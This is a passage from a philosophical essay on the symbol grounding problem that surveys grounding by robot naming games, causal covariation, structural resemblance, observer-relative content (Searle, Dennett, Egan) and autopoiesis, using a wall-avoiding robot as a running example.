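They reviewed eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them fail. They object to the network Harnad uses to find the features of each category. If it learns with supervision, someone has chosen the examples and corrected the answers, and if it learns without supervision, someone has built in biases and feature detectors and checks afterwards whether the resulting groups make sense. They reject artificial evolution because the programmer chooses the fitness formula, and reinforcement learning because the programmer sets the goals and rewards. Meeden's car would also fail, since she set its rewards.

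The objection to a teacher's corrections is stronger than the objection to checking a finished network, because corrections bring the teacher's categories into the network. Checking does not change the network, so it does not give the network's states their content, just as an optician who tests a child's eyes does not give the child's visual states theirs.

Taddeo and Floridi's objection to Rosenstein and Cohen's proposal also seems too strong. Rosenstein and Cohen's robot measures its distance from an object at regular intervals. If it reads 2,000 millimetres and then 2,015, it is moving away. Plotted against time, these readings form curves, and similar encounters produce similar curves. In a simulation of agents that pursued or avoided each other, 100 encounters yielded six typical curves, for categories such as "chase", "contact" and "escape". Rosenstein and Cohen propose that each category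 gets its meaning from the predictions it lets the agent make. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer supplied the coordinate system, and that treating readings as points in it is already an interpretation. But a coordinate system looks like the kind of computational resource they allow. If it counts as a meaning, it is hard to see what an agent could use instead.

Taddeo and Floridi (2008) later proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. Müller argues that this solution also fails their condition, and that nothing could satisfy it. Egan's weaker requirement, that an account of content must not presuppose meaning, keeps what is useful in the condition. Under this requirement, an agent could start with helpful biases, as a frog does, provided we can explain them without mentioning what they mean.

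### Robots that name things

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) bases the claim in his title on experiments in which artificial agents develop a shared vocabulary. His example is a guessing game about colours. Taddeo and Floridi describe the version Vogt studied, which goes back to the robots Vogt and Steels used in 1997. Two robots look at the same scene. The speaker picks an object, finds a category that distinguishes it from the others in view, and says a word for that category. The hearer then guesses which object the word refers to.

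A simplified round might have three colour patches, with hue readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The speaker picks the third, which the category "hue above 0.5" distinguishes from the other two. It has no word for this category, so it makes up "bado". The hearer guesses wrongly, and the speaker indicates the right patch. The hearer then looks for a category of its own that fits only that patch and attaches "bado" to that category. After many rounds, the robots share a set of words that no human gave them.

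Steels tests whether this grounds the words by checking whether the agents become more successful at the game. The robots come closer to meeting Taddeo and Floridi's condition than Cangelosi's network does, because nobody teaches them the words. But the researchers still supply the game, including what counts as success.

Taddeo and Floridi have two further objections to Vogt's version. Vogt defines a symbol as something that already has a form, a meaning and a referent, but they argue that a string of signals has all three only for an interpreter who understands it. They also say that the game shows how robots share grounded symbols, not how the symbols became grounded, and compare the game to giving several learners the same Chinese dictionary. The comparison is unfair, because the robots have cameras and the learners have only characters. But Vogt does concede a good deal by assuming that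 once robots can construct symbols, they do so meaningfully, since how they can do so meaningfully is what he wants to illustrate.

The robots can also succeed when their states respond to different properties. Suppose the hearer's category for "bado" is really "brightness above 0.5". If every patch with a high hue is also bright, the robots will succeed every time. A dim patch with a hue of 0.9 would reveal the mismatch, and more rounds might correct it. Until then, a perfect score is compatible with at least two accounts of what the hearer's state is about.

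Even a reliable shared vocabulary may not be enough for intentionality. Before the robot experiments, *Dynamic Symbol Grounding, State Construction and the Problem of Teleology* (Prem, 1995) examined systems whose symbols served only to refer to objects or to the sensory data those objects produce. Prem argued that such a system does a little more than label its inputs, because it builds a formal model of its surroundings more or less automatically. He thought this could be useful but could not solve the problem of intentionality. In his own demonstration, a network sorted distorted pictures of 5 by 5 pixels into categories without a teacher, and a human then decided which label went with which category.

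Steels and Vogt's robots invent their own labels, so they avoid that last difficulty. But they use the labels only in the game, and a robot that has identified a "bado" does not then fetch it or avoid it. The labels are also single names, not the combinations that Harnad wanted. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi argues that the step from labels that point at things to relations between symbols most needs research.

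Another of Prem's experiments suggests why use might matter. He trained a network to distinguish two occurrences of the same picture in a sequence, then tried to attach labels for the pictures to its hidden states. This failed when the system could form only a few categories, although labels for the network's outputs worked. According to Prem, the hidden layer had formed states that were useful for the task but did not correspond to individual pictures. An observer therefore has to know the network's task to label such states.

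Dorffner and Prem imagine a household robot that learns the word "glasses" by failing to fetch them, breaking them, and telling them apart from sunglasses. The word would affect what the robot does, but the desire for the glasses would be the owner's, not the robot's.

### Causal covariation

One suggestion about what the sensors contribute is causal covariation, the theory that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. This theory faces the disjunction problem. Cash, in *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, gives the example of Diedre, who has learned to recognise kangaroos. If a wallaby activates the same state in her, the theory implies that the state means "kangaroo or wallaby" and that she has made no mistake.

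Better statistics do not remove the problem. Suppose the robot's hidden unit becomes active 200 times in a day, 190 times near a wall and 10 times in bright glare from a window. We might say that the state means whatever is most likely to be present when it is active:

$$P(\text{wall} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95$$

$$P(\text{wall or glare} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{200}{200} = 1$$

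"Wall or glare" has a higher probability than "wall", and adding an alternative can never lower the probability. The rule therefore selects the content that makes every activation correct. Requiring a probability of only 0.9 would admit both "wall" and "wall or glare". Avoiding the word "or" does not help either, because "strong infrared at the sensor" also has a probability of 1.

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that only the learning period determines what the unit means. If the robot learned in a room with the blinds down, only walls activated the unit during training, so the unit means "wall". Glare that activates it later produces an error. Jerry Fodor objected that a causal law also covers what would have happened. If glare activates the unit now, it would have activated it during training if someone had raised the blinds. The training therefore connected the unit to "wall or glare",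 even though no glare occurred.

Cash considers counting only the causes that have occurred, since it seems odd for Diedre's state to be about wallabies when she has never met one. But he prefers to give the state a descriptive content. If she had learned from kangaroos and walruses alone, her state might mean "animal that gets around by hopping on its back legs", which covers wallabies without listing them. He thinks the name "kangaroo" misleads us and "representation #7934" would be better. If we treat the robot's unit the same way, its content might be "strong infrared". That is less contrived than "wall or glare", but the swerve at the window still doesn't count as a mistake.

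For a network, Fodor's objection depends on when we imagine the glare appearing. If the robot sees glare just once, at the end of training, the unit becomes active, as he says. If there had been glare throughout training, the trainer could have punished the robot for swerving at it, and the weights might have developed so that glare no longer activated the unit. We could then say that the unit means "wall" because further training would have removed its response to glare.

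This makes error possible, but the standard for error depends on the trainer's aims. A trainer who wanted the robot to stay out of the sun would have rewarded the same swerve. Covariation alone provides no standard, so functional theories try to find one in what learning or selection shaped a state to do.

### Structural resemblance

Covariation deals with one state at a time, but states can also resemble the world as a group. No dot on a map looks like a town, yet the distances between the dots match the distances between the towns. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure a homomorphism. Moisl uses the case in which distances stay in proportion. If $f$ assigns an internal state to each thing in some domain, this means that for every pair of things $x$ and $y$:

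$$d(f(x), f(y)) = c \cdot d(x, y)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two things or between two states, and $c$ is a fixed scale. On a 1:50,000 map, $c$ is 1/50,000.

Moisl accepts Searle's argument about programs but thinks a network can have original intentionality, which he also calls "intrinsic". He trained a network to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. The inputs were the 26 letters, each drawn on a 12-by-12 pixel grid. He then compared the distances between the letters, treated as lists of 144 numbers, with the distances between their hidden states.

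With very few hidden units, the correlation between the two sets of distances was poor. It rose quickly as he added units, was strong from about 25 units, and levelled off between 0.90 and 0.95. Letters with similar shapes therefore tended to have similar hidden states, although nobody had arranged this.

In Moisl's full model, one network of this kind receives spoken words, another receives images, and a third associates their hidden states. He argues that these states are about the world because the environment causes them, their structure resembles the environment's, and they affect what the system does. He admits that the model does not cover abstract words such as "truth", for which there is no sensory input that a hidden state could resemble.

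The experiment is good evidence that a self-organised hidden layer can preserve the structure of its inputs. Moisl also obtained maximum correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with randomly generated patterns of zeros and ones, which did not depict anything. This result supports the mathematical claim, but it also shows that a hidden layer can resemble its inputs whether or not they come from a world that it could be about.

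A more general difficulty is that the same structure matches many domains. Suppose the activation of one of the robot's units is 0.2 when a wall is 30 centimetres away, 0.4 at 20 centimetres and 0.6 at 10 centimetres. Equal steps in activation go with equal steps in distance, so the structure matches. But it matches other things as well:

| Activation | Distance to the wall | Distance, reversed | Water in a kettle | House in a street |
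|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 cm | 10 cm | 20 °C | number 1 |
| 0.4 | 20 cm | 20 cm | 40 °C | number 3 |
| 0.6 | 10 cm | 30 cm | 60 °C | number 5 |

Each of these mappings keeps the steps in proportion, so the structure does not even settle which activation means "near" and which means "far". Using more states would exclude some matches but could never leave only one. For example, a perfect scale model of a city matches every other perfect model of it as well as it matches the city. The city also resembles the model, but we do not say that the city represents it.

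Moisl could reply that he requires a causal connection too. The kettle and the houses have never affected the robot's unit, and the reversed mapping gets the causes wrong. Combining causes with structure is better than using either alone, because it allows for degrees of accuracy. Once something has determined that a map is of Paris, a misplaced street is an error. But causes must now determine what the states are about, and the wall and the infrared light it reflects are both causes. If glare raises the unit to 0.6, the state could be wrong about a wall 10 centimetres away or right about the infrared, and the resemblance does not determine which.

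A connection to the world may still be necessary for content. Without one, nothing would make the robot's state about the wall rather than the kettle. Even a thought about something that does not exist might depend on such a connection indirectly, since Harnad's learner could build "unicorn" from "horse" and "horn". But a connection is not enough. Tree rings are causally and structurally connected to the years of growth, yet they have no content for the tree, which does not use them. The robot does use its states to steer, but its sensors and the structure of its states cannot explain why an unnecessary turn would be a mistake for the robot, and not just for the people who wanted it to avoid walls.

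## Observer-relative meaning: content as something ascribed

If neither the robot's sensors nor the structure of its states can make an unnecessary turn a mistake for the robot, perhaps it is a mistake only for us. Several philosophers have made similar claims, but they mean different things. On one view, content is like the value of a banknote, which exists only because people treat the note as money. On another, it is like a table's centre of gravity, which is not a physical part of the table but is there whether or not anyone calculates it. On a third, it is like a film's subtitles, which help viewers follow the film but do not affect how it runs.

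Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues that the content of a computer's states, like the value of a banknote, exists only relative to observers. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity and holds that they are real patterns, which we can see when we treat a system as having beliefs and desires. Egan, in her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that we always ascribe content to a state for pragmatic reasons, and that the state has its causal effects without that content.

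### Is syntax in the eye of the beholder?

Ten years after his Chinese room argument, Searle asked what makes a physical state a symbol in the first place. His target was the idea that the brain is a digital computer and so has a syntax, which means symbols with formal features, such as shape and order, and rules that apply to those features. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, sets out the argument in four steps:

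1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols, so its definition is syntactic.
2. Syntactic features are formal, roughly a matter of shapes.
3. A physical system has formal features only relative to a mapping that an outside observer provides.
4. Physical systems are therefore syntactic, and hence computational, only relative to that mapping and not intrinsically.

Searle also concludes that nobody could discover that a brain is intrinsically a computer, although anyone could give it a computational interpretation. He further concludes that syntax cannot cause behaviour, because only the physical states have causal powers.

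The third step matters most, and a simple circuit illustrates it. Searle mentions electrical gates that work with 4 and 7 volts, where it is only a convention which voltage counts as 1. Suppose a gate puts out 7 volts when both of its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise:

| Inputs | Output | If 7 volts means 1 | If 4 volts means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
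| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Under the first convention the gate computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, while under the second it computes "or". Nothing in the gate itself makes either convention the correct one.

Searle goes further and claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. On the textbook definition of computation, everything would then be a digital computer. He concedes that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between the program's states. But he thinks computation would still be relative to an observer, just as an object found in nature with the shape of a chair could function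 as a chair only relative to someone who used it as one.

Searle gives the example of a nail computing how far to travel into a board. We could describe hammering this way, but the blow and the density of the wood completely explain how far the nail goes. Similarly, saying that the robot computes an obstacle's position would not add a cause to those already at work in its circuits.

The gate's labels are a convention, but some facts about the gate do not depend on them. Its output is high only when both inputs are high, whatever anyone calls the voltages, and both computational descriptions capture this. An observer may therefore choose the labels, but the organisation they describe exists before that choice.

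### Why consciousness comes in

An ordinary computer has users who can interpret its states. Searle asks who the user is if the brain is also a computer. He thinks cognitive scientists tacitly assume a homunculus, a little person in the head who reads the brain's symbols.

As Preston explains, Searle considers computation observer-relative but the content of a mental state observer-independent. Searle's example is seeing a car come towards you. A computational model of vision might print a sentence saying that a car is coming. When you see the car, light sets off electrochemical reactions that result in a conscious visual experience, and this experience is about the car without anyone having to interpret it.

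Thompson connects this with another of Searle's views, that a state can be mental only if it is at least potentially accessible to consciousness. A belief you are not thinking about meets this condition because you could bring it to mind. Together, these views imply that only conscious agents can give a physical system a syntax, although Thompson notes that Searle does not say so explicitly.

Some philosophers go further and derive all original content from conscious experience, a view known as phenomenal intentionality. Searle's condition, by contrast, only excludes states that could never become conscious. On either view, training could give the robot's hidden unit content of its own only if it helped to make the robot conscious. The unit goes to 1.6 beside a box, but that is no evidence that training had this effect.

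### The genetic code

Thompson thinks he can refute Searle's claim about syntax without settling anything about consciousness. He first observes that a thing can really have a property without having it intrinsically. For example, a woman is really an aunt, but only in relation to a niece or nephew. So even if syntax is relational, we can still ask whether an observer assigns it to a system or discovers it there.

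Like Rocha, Thompson does not think the patterns in the Game of Life are enough. He wants a system, such as the living cell, whose syntax arises from its own operation and affects what it does.

DNA is a long chain made of four kinds of unit, called bases. Each group of three bases, or triplet, specifies an amino acid, and the cell links amino acids together to make proteins. Thompson gives four reasons for calling this relation a code:

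- It is nearly universal. Apart from mitochondria, AAG specifies the amino acid lysine in everything from bacteria to humans.
- It is arbitrary. AAG specifies lysine and GGC specifies glycine, but the biologist John Maynard Smith found it hard to see why the reverse would be any better or worse.
- It is compositional, since triplets can occur in a great many different orders.
- It is digital. A triplet either is AAG or is not, and small physical differences between two AAGs do not matter.

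Cells were making proteins in this way long before there were biologists, so the code does not depend on an outside reader. But the gate's output does not depend on one either. Thompson draws on the physicist and theoretical biologist Howard Pattee to explain what is special about the cell.

Pattee asked in 1977 how we can tell whether a system has an internal language, since we might call some of its structures descriptions only because they happen to fit the rules of one of our languages. He answered that the system must read and write its own messages. A cell writes when it synthesises DNA and reads when it makes proteins according to the genetic code. Pattee later called this arrangement "semantic closure". *Symbols and dynamics in the brain* (Cariani, 2001) describes it as an organism interpreting its own symbols to keep constructing its body.

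Reading DNA ends in an enzyme, which is no longer code. The enzyme forms when a chain of amino acids folds into a three-dimensional shape. DNA contains no description of this folding, which follows physical laws. The enzyme then takes part in the cell's chemistry, which depends on rates, whereas what a triplet specifies does not depend on how fast the cell reads it. DNA also helps to produce the proteins that the cell needs to read it.

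Thompson adds that "coding" is shorthand for a long and very stable series of chemical events, not a special kind of cause. He also rejects the comparison of DNA to software and protein to hardware, because the code works only as part of the cell's metabolism.

### How far the reply reaches

Searle could take that abbreviation as a concession. He accepts that we can discover patterns in nature, but denies that a pattern functions as a computation without an agent to interpret it. If chemistry explains everything the cell does, perhaps the code is only our way of summarising the chemistry.

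But Searle also says that hearts intrinsically pump blood, and that devices such as carburettors are defined by their physical effects. We can likewise define reading a triplet by its effect, which is to add a particular amino acid to a chain. If pumping does not need an observer, it is hard to see why reading a triplet should. Searle could insist that only a conscious being can read anything, but he would need a separate argument for that. Thompson's example therefore seems to refute the claim that syntax always depends on an outside observer. Biologists sympathetic to Thompson's approach may still dispute this. Humberto Maturana, whose work on self-producing systems Thompson draws on, assigned talk of codes to the observer.

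The reply establishes much less about content. AAG leads to lysine, but it does not follow that AAG is about lysine in a way that could be right or wrong. If the cell adds a different amino acid and we say it has misread the triplet, we are assuming that lysine was correct, and the code alone does not explain what makes it correct. Lysine also takes part in the process that reads the triplet, whereas the box that a robot's state is about has to be outside the robot.

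The robot's hidden unit shares only some of the code's features. Its activation is arbitrary in the sense that another trained network might use a high value for "clear on the left". But it isn't digital, because the wheels would turn at slightly different speeds if the activation were 1.5 instead of 1.6. It also doesn't combine with other activations into ordered strings. One might call the motors' response to it reading, but the network does not produce or maintain the motors.

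Like Rocha, Thompson does not count neural networks trained by backpropagation as autonomous. In unsupervised networks, cooperation and competition among the units change the connections, which he considers a key aspect of autonomy. He is hopeful about adaptive resonance theory networks, developed by Stephen Grossberg, Gail Carpenter and their colleagues. Such a network forms stable, often digital categories from its inputs, and these categories then influence what it does next.

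A network of this kind might well have an internal code that no observer assigned to it. Having such a code would not settle whether its categories were about anything, as the two-unit map that sorted infrared readings showed. The cell is such a convincing case because it produces itself, so extending Thompson's argument to trained networks also requires explaining why a network can read its own states without producing its own parts.

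### Patterns we could bet on

Thompson remarks that Dennett's position is almost the reverse of Searle's. Searle thinks that minds have intrinsic content and that nothing has intrinsic syntax. Dennett is willing to describe a brain as a syntactic mechanism, but denies that any content is intrinsic.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance we use the laws of physics, from the design stance we assume the thing works as designed, and from the intentional stance we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His example is throwing a brick at someone. If we assume she sees it coming and does not want to be hurt, we can easily predict she will duck, whereas trying to predict this by tracing the light to her eyes and the signals through her nerves would be hopeless.

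The success of such predictions needs an explanation, and Dennett's is that there is a real pattern in the behaviour. He makes "real pattern" precise by borrowing a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Take a picture made of 900 black or white dots. We can always transmit it dot by dot, using 900 bits. If the dots form regular black and white bars with nine dots out of place, we can send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, so if the rule takes 50 bits, the total is

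$$50 + 9 \times 10 = 140 \text{ bits}$$

The picture contains a pattern because some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Dennett stresses that such a description exists "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If there are so many exceptions that no description is shorter than the list, the picture no longer contains a pattern.

Dennett applies this to the computer that people have designed inside the Game of Life, which could play chess. He cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about ten trillion cells, filling a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Someone who knew the rules of Life could in principle calculate each cell's next state, but someone who realised that the configuration was playing chess could work out a good move and predict the result in her head.

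*Dennett y el realismo fisicista* describes Dennett's response to a related objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, that an alien able to compute every physical chain of causes might seem to have no need to attribute beliefs and desires. Dennett replied that the alien would miss something real if it never took the intentional stance.

Dennett also thinks these patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window attracts a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and whether passers-by can understand the sign predicts this better than the colour of its lettering. Dennett concludes that anyone who finds a reliable pattern of this sort has found a causal power. He also distinguishes real patterns from imaginary ones by whether people can profit from betting on them, and says nobody has become rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

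A similar argument can exclude Searle's wall. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system instantiates a pattern well when a short program can interpret the system as having that pattern. To find WordStar in the wall, the interpreting program would presumably need an enormous list pairing each arrangement of molecules with a state of WordStar, and all the structure would come from that list rather than from the wall.

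Several patterns can be present in the same behaviour, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants content to be definite. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Both usually predict her behaviour well, but they ascribe somewhat different beliefs to her and sometimes disagree about what she will do. For example, Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones does not. One of them will be wrong about that, but over the years their records may be equally good. Dennett thinks that in such a case there might be no deeper fact about which beliefs she really had. The observer would choose which pattern to use, but the patterns would exist independently of that choice.

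### Content as a gloss

Egan claims that no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it is about. She also claims that content is not essential to the state, so the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for pragmatic reasons. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that Egan offers this account as an alternative both to realism and to fictionalism, the view that representations are useful fictions. The states themselves are real causes of behaviour, so they are not fictions.

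What is left for the theory to describe if content is only a gloss? Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, sets out her distinction between mathematical and cognitive content. The robot's hidden unit makes a good example. If $L$ and $R$ are the left and right sensor readings, its activation is

$$a = \max(0,\ 2L - R)$$

This formula gives the mathematical content. "Obstacle on the left" would be cognitive content, which on Egan's view is a heuristic that helps us see what the mechanism is for. If we replaced the infrared sensors with sensors for visible light, the formula would stay the same, but we would probably change the gloss to "light on the left".

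Neuroscientists seem to choose contents in much this way. Baker and colleagues discuss cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. One could say such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or an element of a texture. The cell fires in the same way whoever is studying it, but a researcher who studies how we separate objects has reason to prefer the boundary, while one who studies fabrics might prefer the texture.

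Egan thus disagrees with Searle about computation. Her response to Kirchhoff's book is titled "Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute". In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff argues that models of neural computation are idealisations, which he thinks has serious implications for realism about such computation.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of Egan's position "uneasy bedfellows". One reason for unease is that a vehicle is supposed to carry content, so if the content is optional, it is not obvious why the state should count as a vehicle and not just as a cause. Egan can say that the state is a vehicle because it plays a part in a computation. But the gate computed "and" or "or" depending on how we labelled its voltages, so some of the computational description may be a gloss as well.

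Matthen agrees that the mathematical content is important, but objects that we need its relation to cognitive content to understand how a perceiver relates to its environment. The robot makes this plausible. The formula explains why the robot's wheels turn at certain speeds, but to explain why it rarely hits anything, we have to add that strong infrared usually comes from a nearby surface. That fact about the room doesn't depend on what we find convenient. Egan can accept it, since it concerns the robot's surroundings and does not add another cause inside the network. But it limits which glosses are useful, because "water in a kettle" would explain nothing about the robot's success.

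### Who interprets the interpreter?

An engineer who says that a robot's hidden unit means "obstacle on the left" must have thoughts about the unit and about obstacles. If all content comes from interpretation, her thoughts have content only because someone interprets them, and that person's thoughts need an interpreter too. It would not help if she and a colleague interpreted each other, because each would already need thoughts with content to interpret the other.

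This regress is a serious objection to the claim that interpretation creates all content. It has the same form as Bickhard's argument that not every representation can be a code. But some views in which an observer plays a part are not affected by it.

Searle avoids the regress because he thinks that only the content of machines, words and the like depends on interpreters. For him, the regress ends with conscious beings, whose states have content intrinsically. He says that specific neurobiological processes cause this intentionality, but he does not explain how they make a state about a car and not about something else. Without that explanation, his account does not let us decide whether another system could also end the regress.

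Dennett's answer has two parts, one of which concerns the homunculus. Searle illustrates this part with a computer that multiplies six by eight. A homunculus that can multiply could be replaced by one that can only add, and so adds six to itself seven times. That one could be replaced by others that only convert numbers to binary and operate on the binary symbols. At the bottom, simple switches change between 0 and 1, and nobody needs to understand anything. Searle objects that someone still has to interpret the switches' states as 0s and 1s. Thompson's cell weakens this objection because it suggests that a system's own parts can interpret its states.

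The other part follows from Dennett's definition of a real pattern. The engineer's beliefs are patterns in her behaviour that exist whether or not anyone describes them, so she can interpret the robot without first being interpreted herself. Dennett does say that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, but this means only that someone could recognise it. He also argues that our own content is no more original than a machine's, because evolution designed us.

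This is a good answer to the regress, though it leaves some content indefinite. If the engineer's behaviour fits two patterns equally well, there may be no fact about which of two thoughts she had about the robot.

What Egan should say is less clear. Her account includes our thoughts about Paris and Napoleon, so it presumably also applies to the thoughts of a scientist who supplies a gloss. She can reply that brain states cause the scientist to speak as he does, and that giving those states a content as well is optional. This does not lead to an endless series of causes. But she justifies a gloss by its usefulness for someone's purposes, and a purpose is about something. If purposes have their content only through a further gloss, we still need to know whose purposes justify that gloss.

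### Two people watch the robot

Suppose the robot's owner and a technician both watch it on the day its hidden unit becomes active 190 times near a wall and 10 times in glare from a window. The robot turns each time. The owner says that it avoids walls, so she has to treat 10 of the 200 turns (5%) as noise. The technician, who has an infrared camera, says that it avoids strong infrared, which fits every turn.

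Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, because both people would win money by betting on the robot's turns. The technician would win more, but he needs a camera, and the owner can predict the turns by eye. However, only the owner has a reason to count the robot's turns at the window as mistakes.

The intentional stance is also less useful here than it is with people. An observer can already predict what the robot will do from two sensor readings and a short formula, so describing its beliefs and wants saves little effort. Meeden's car switched between seeking and avoiding a light, and saying "it is now looking for the light" summarises many moves and much changing activity in the network. If content consists of useful patterns, it comes in degrees, and the car has more of it than the robot.

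Now suppose that everyone leaves the building and the robot goes on driving around by itself. The three views differ about what remains:

| View | In the empty building | Is a turn at the window a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | physical processes, but no content | only by the standards of people who use the robot |
| Dennett | the same patterns as before | yes on one real pattern, no on another |
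| Egan | the same mechanism, with nobody to gloss it | it depends on the gloss, and so on what someone wants to explain |

So the robot's states would lose their content on Searle's view, keep whatever content they had on Dennett's, and lose their gloss but still cause the same turns on Egan's. None of these views gives a reason to prefer "wall" to "strong infrared" that is independent of the people who describe or use the robot. The owner prefers "wall" because she does not want her furniture damaged. The choice would be independent of her only if turning away from an empty patch of sunlight were bad for the robot itself.

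## Autopoiesis: meaning as a product of self-maintenance

Some things are bad for a living being whether or not anyone describes them. A bacterium without food, for example, runs out of energy and dies. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis to explain what sets living systems apart from ordinary machines. Other writers have since used it to argue that meaning begins with life, and that a trained robot therefore has none of its own.

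### How a cell makes itself

A cell takes in nutrients through its membrane. Its enzymes turn them into energy and building materials, which the cell uses to make more enzymes and membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, and the cell needs the enzymes to renew the membrane. Autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", is the organisation of a system that continually produces its own components and boundary. Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, still called this a "circular organization".

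Ziemke and Sharkey explain that a system's organisation, in the technical sense used here, is the set of relations its components must have for it to be a system of that kind. Its structure is the actual components and their actual relations. A cell gradually replaces its molecules, so its structure keeps changing while its organisation stays the same. If the circle of production stops, the organisation is lost and the cell is dead, even though nearly all its molecules are still there.

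A robot can also keep its organisation when its structure changes, for example when someone fits a new wheel, but the wheel comes from a factory. Maturana and Varela call a machine allopoietic if processes outside it make its components and its own operation produces something other than itself. A heating system with a thermostat regulates itself, but it is still allopoietic because it keeps a temperature constant and not, like a cell, its own organisation.

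Structural coupling is Maturana and Varela's term for the way a living system and its surroundings change together over time. The surroundings trigger changes in the system, but the system's structure determines what those changes are. Lactose can trigger a bacterium to make the enzymes that digest it, but only if the bacterium has the genes for them. The system also changes its surroundings. Bacteria in milk turn some of its sugar into acid, which affects what can live there next. After many such changes, the system and its surroundings fit each other, although neither contains a description of the other.

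### The tick and the functional circle

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) had reached similar ideas decades earlier, apparently without Maturana and Varela knowing of his work. His best-known example is a tick that hangs on a branch until a mammal passes:

| Cue | What the tick does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| butyric acid from the mammal's skin | lets go of the branch | it lands on the mammal |
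| hair | moves about | it finds bare skin |
| warmth | bores into the skin | it drinks blood |

Each row is a functional circle, in which a cue leads to an action and the action changes what the animal senses next. An animal's Umwelt, or subjective world, consists of what it can sense and what it can do. The tick's Umwelt contains three cues and three actions. It need not contain a mammal, because the tick doesn't have to connect the smell, the hair and the warmth as properties of one object.

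Uexküll accepted that each step was a reflex with a physical or chemical cause, but he thought a list of reflexes left out how they form a purposeful whole. He attributed this unity to the way animals develop. A watchmaker makes the parts of a watch and then assembles them according to a plan, whereas a newt grows its own organs from a single cell. The newt contains both the rule for its construction and the material to carry it out, while the watch follows its maker's rules and cannot repair itself.

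The robot in the room also has a functional circle, since each turn changes its sensor readings, so a functional circle is not enough to distinguish the tick from the robot. Ziemke and Sharkey add that trained robots have other features Uexküll reserved for organisms. The robots' responses depend on their past, and training can divide a single controller into specialised parts instead of assembling it from parts made in advance.

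Claus Emmeche's *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* (2001) argues that robots, unlike organisms, do not experience an Umwelt in the full sense. Autopoiesis suggests another difference, which we can describe without settling who is conscious. The tick's three circles end in a meal, which the tick needs to survive.

### When sugar is food

Varela used the example of bacteria that swim towards higher concentrations of sugar. A chemist can describe a sugar molecule completely without mentioning that it is food, because it is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it. According to Varela, sugar is significant to the bacterium because the bacterium must maintain itself and can metabolise sugar to do so.

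Being food, like being an aunt, is a relation that does not depend on an observer. It also gives us a reason to call some of the bacterium's behaviour a failure. Bacteria swim towards some substances that fit their sugar receptors but are useless to their metabolism. A bacterium that does this spends energy and gets none back, so it has failed by a standard that comes from its own survival. By contrast, the robot's swerve at the window is a failure only by its owner's standards.

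However, a failed attempt need not involve a false state. The bacterium's internal state might mean "sugar ahead", which is false, or "more of my receptors are occupied than a moment ago", which is true. The same choice arose for the robot's hidden unit. The bacterium's need for sugar explains why swimming towards the substance wasted energy, but does not determine whether the state that led to it misrepresented anything.

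### Maturana's observer

Maturana would have objected to looking for a neural state that represents the outside world. He starts from the principle that "anything said is said by an observer". An observer can see both an animal and its surroundings, and notice that they correspond. The animal's nervous system has access only to relations of activity among its own cells, so it cannot distinguish two events that produce the same activity. He concludes that when people talk about representation, they are describing a correspondence that the observer sees.

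He compares an animal to a pilot who lands in complete darkness by keeping the instrument readings within certain limits. When the pilot climbs out, friends congratulate the pilot on a perfect landing. This bewilders the pilot, who was only controlling some readings.

Another comparison involves two groups of thirteen builders. The first group has a leader and a book of plans that show the finished house. In the second group, each worker has a copy of the same instructions, which specify only what to do in a given position and relation to the other workers, without mentioning a house. Both groups build the same house, but only the first has a representation of it. Maturana thinks genes and nervous systems work like the second group's instructions. One might say the same of the weights of the robot's network, which specify how to turn sensor readings into wheel speeds and contain nothing like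 a picture of a box.

These comparisons show that a system can produce a complicated result without a picture of it, but not that its internal states carry no information about its surroundings. The pilot landed safely because the altimeter reading depended on the plane's height. With a faulty altimeter, the pilot could have kept every reading within its limits and still crashed. We need the relation between the readings and the ground to explain the landing, even if the pilot never thinks about it.

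Maturana also denies that living systems are goal-directed, which creates a problem for Varela's example. If the bacterium has no goal, perhaps its failure is also something only an observer sees. Villalobos (2014) takes this view in *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind*, arguing that we should not explain living beings by purposes or norms because we do not explain rivers and stars that way. He thinks that observers project goals and agency onto living systems, and that intentionality and representational content appear only with language.

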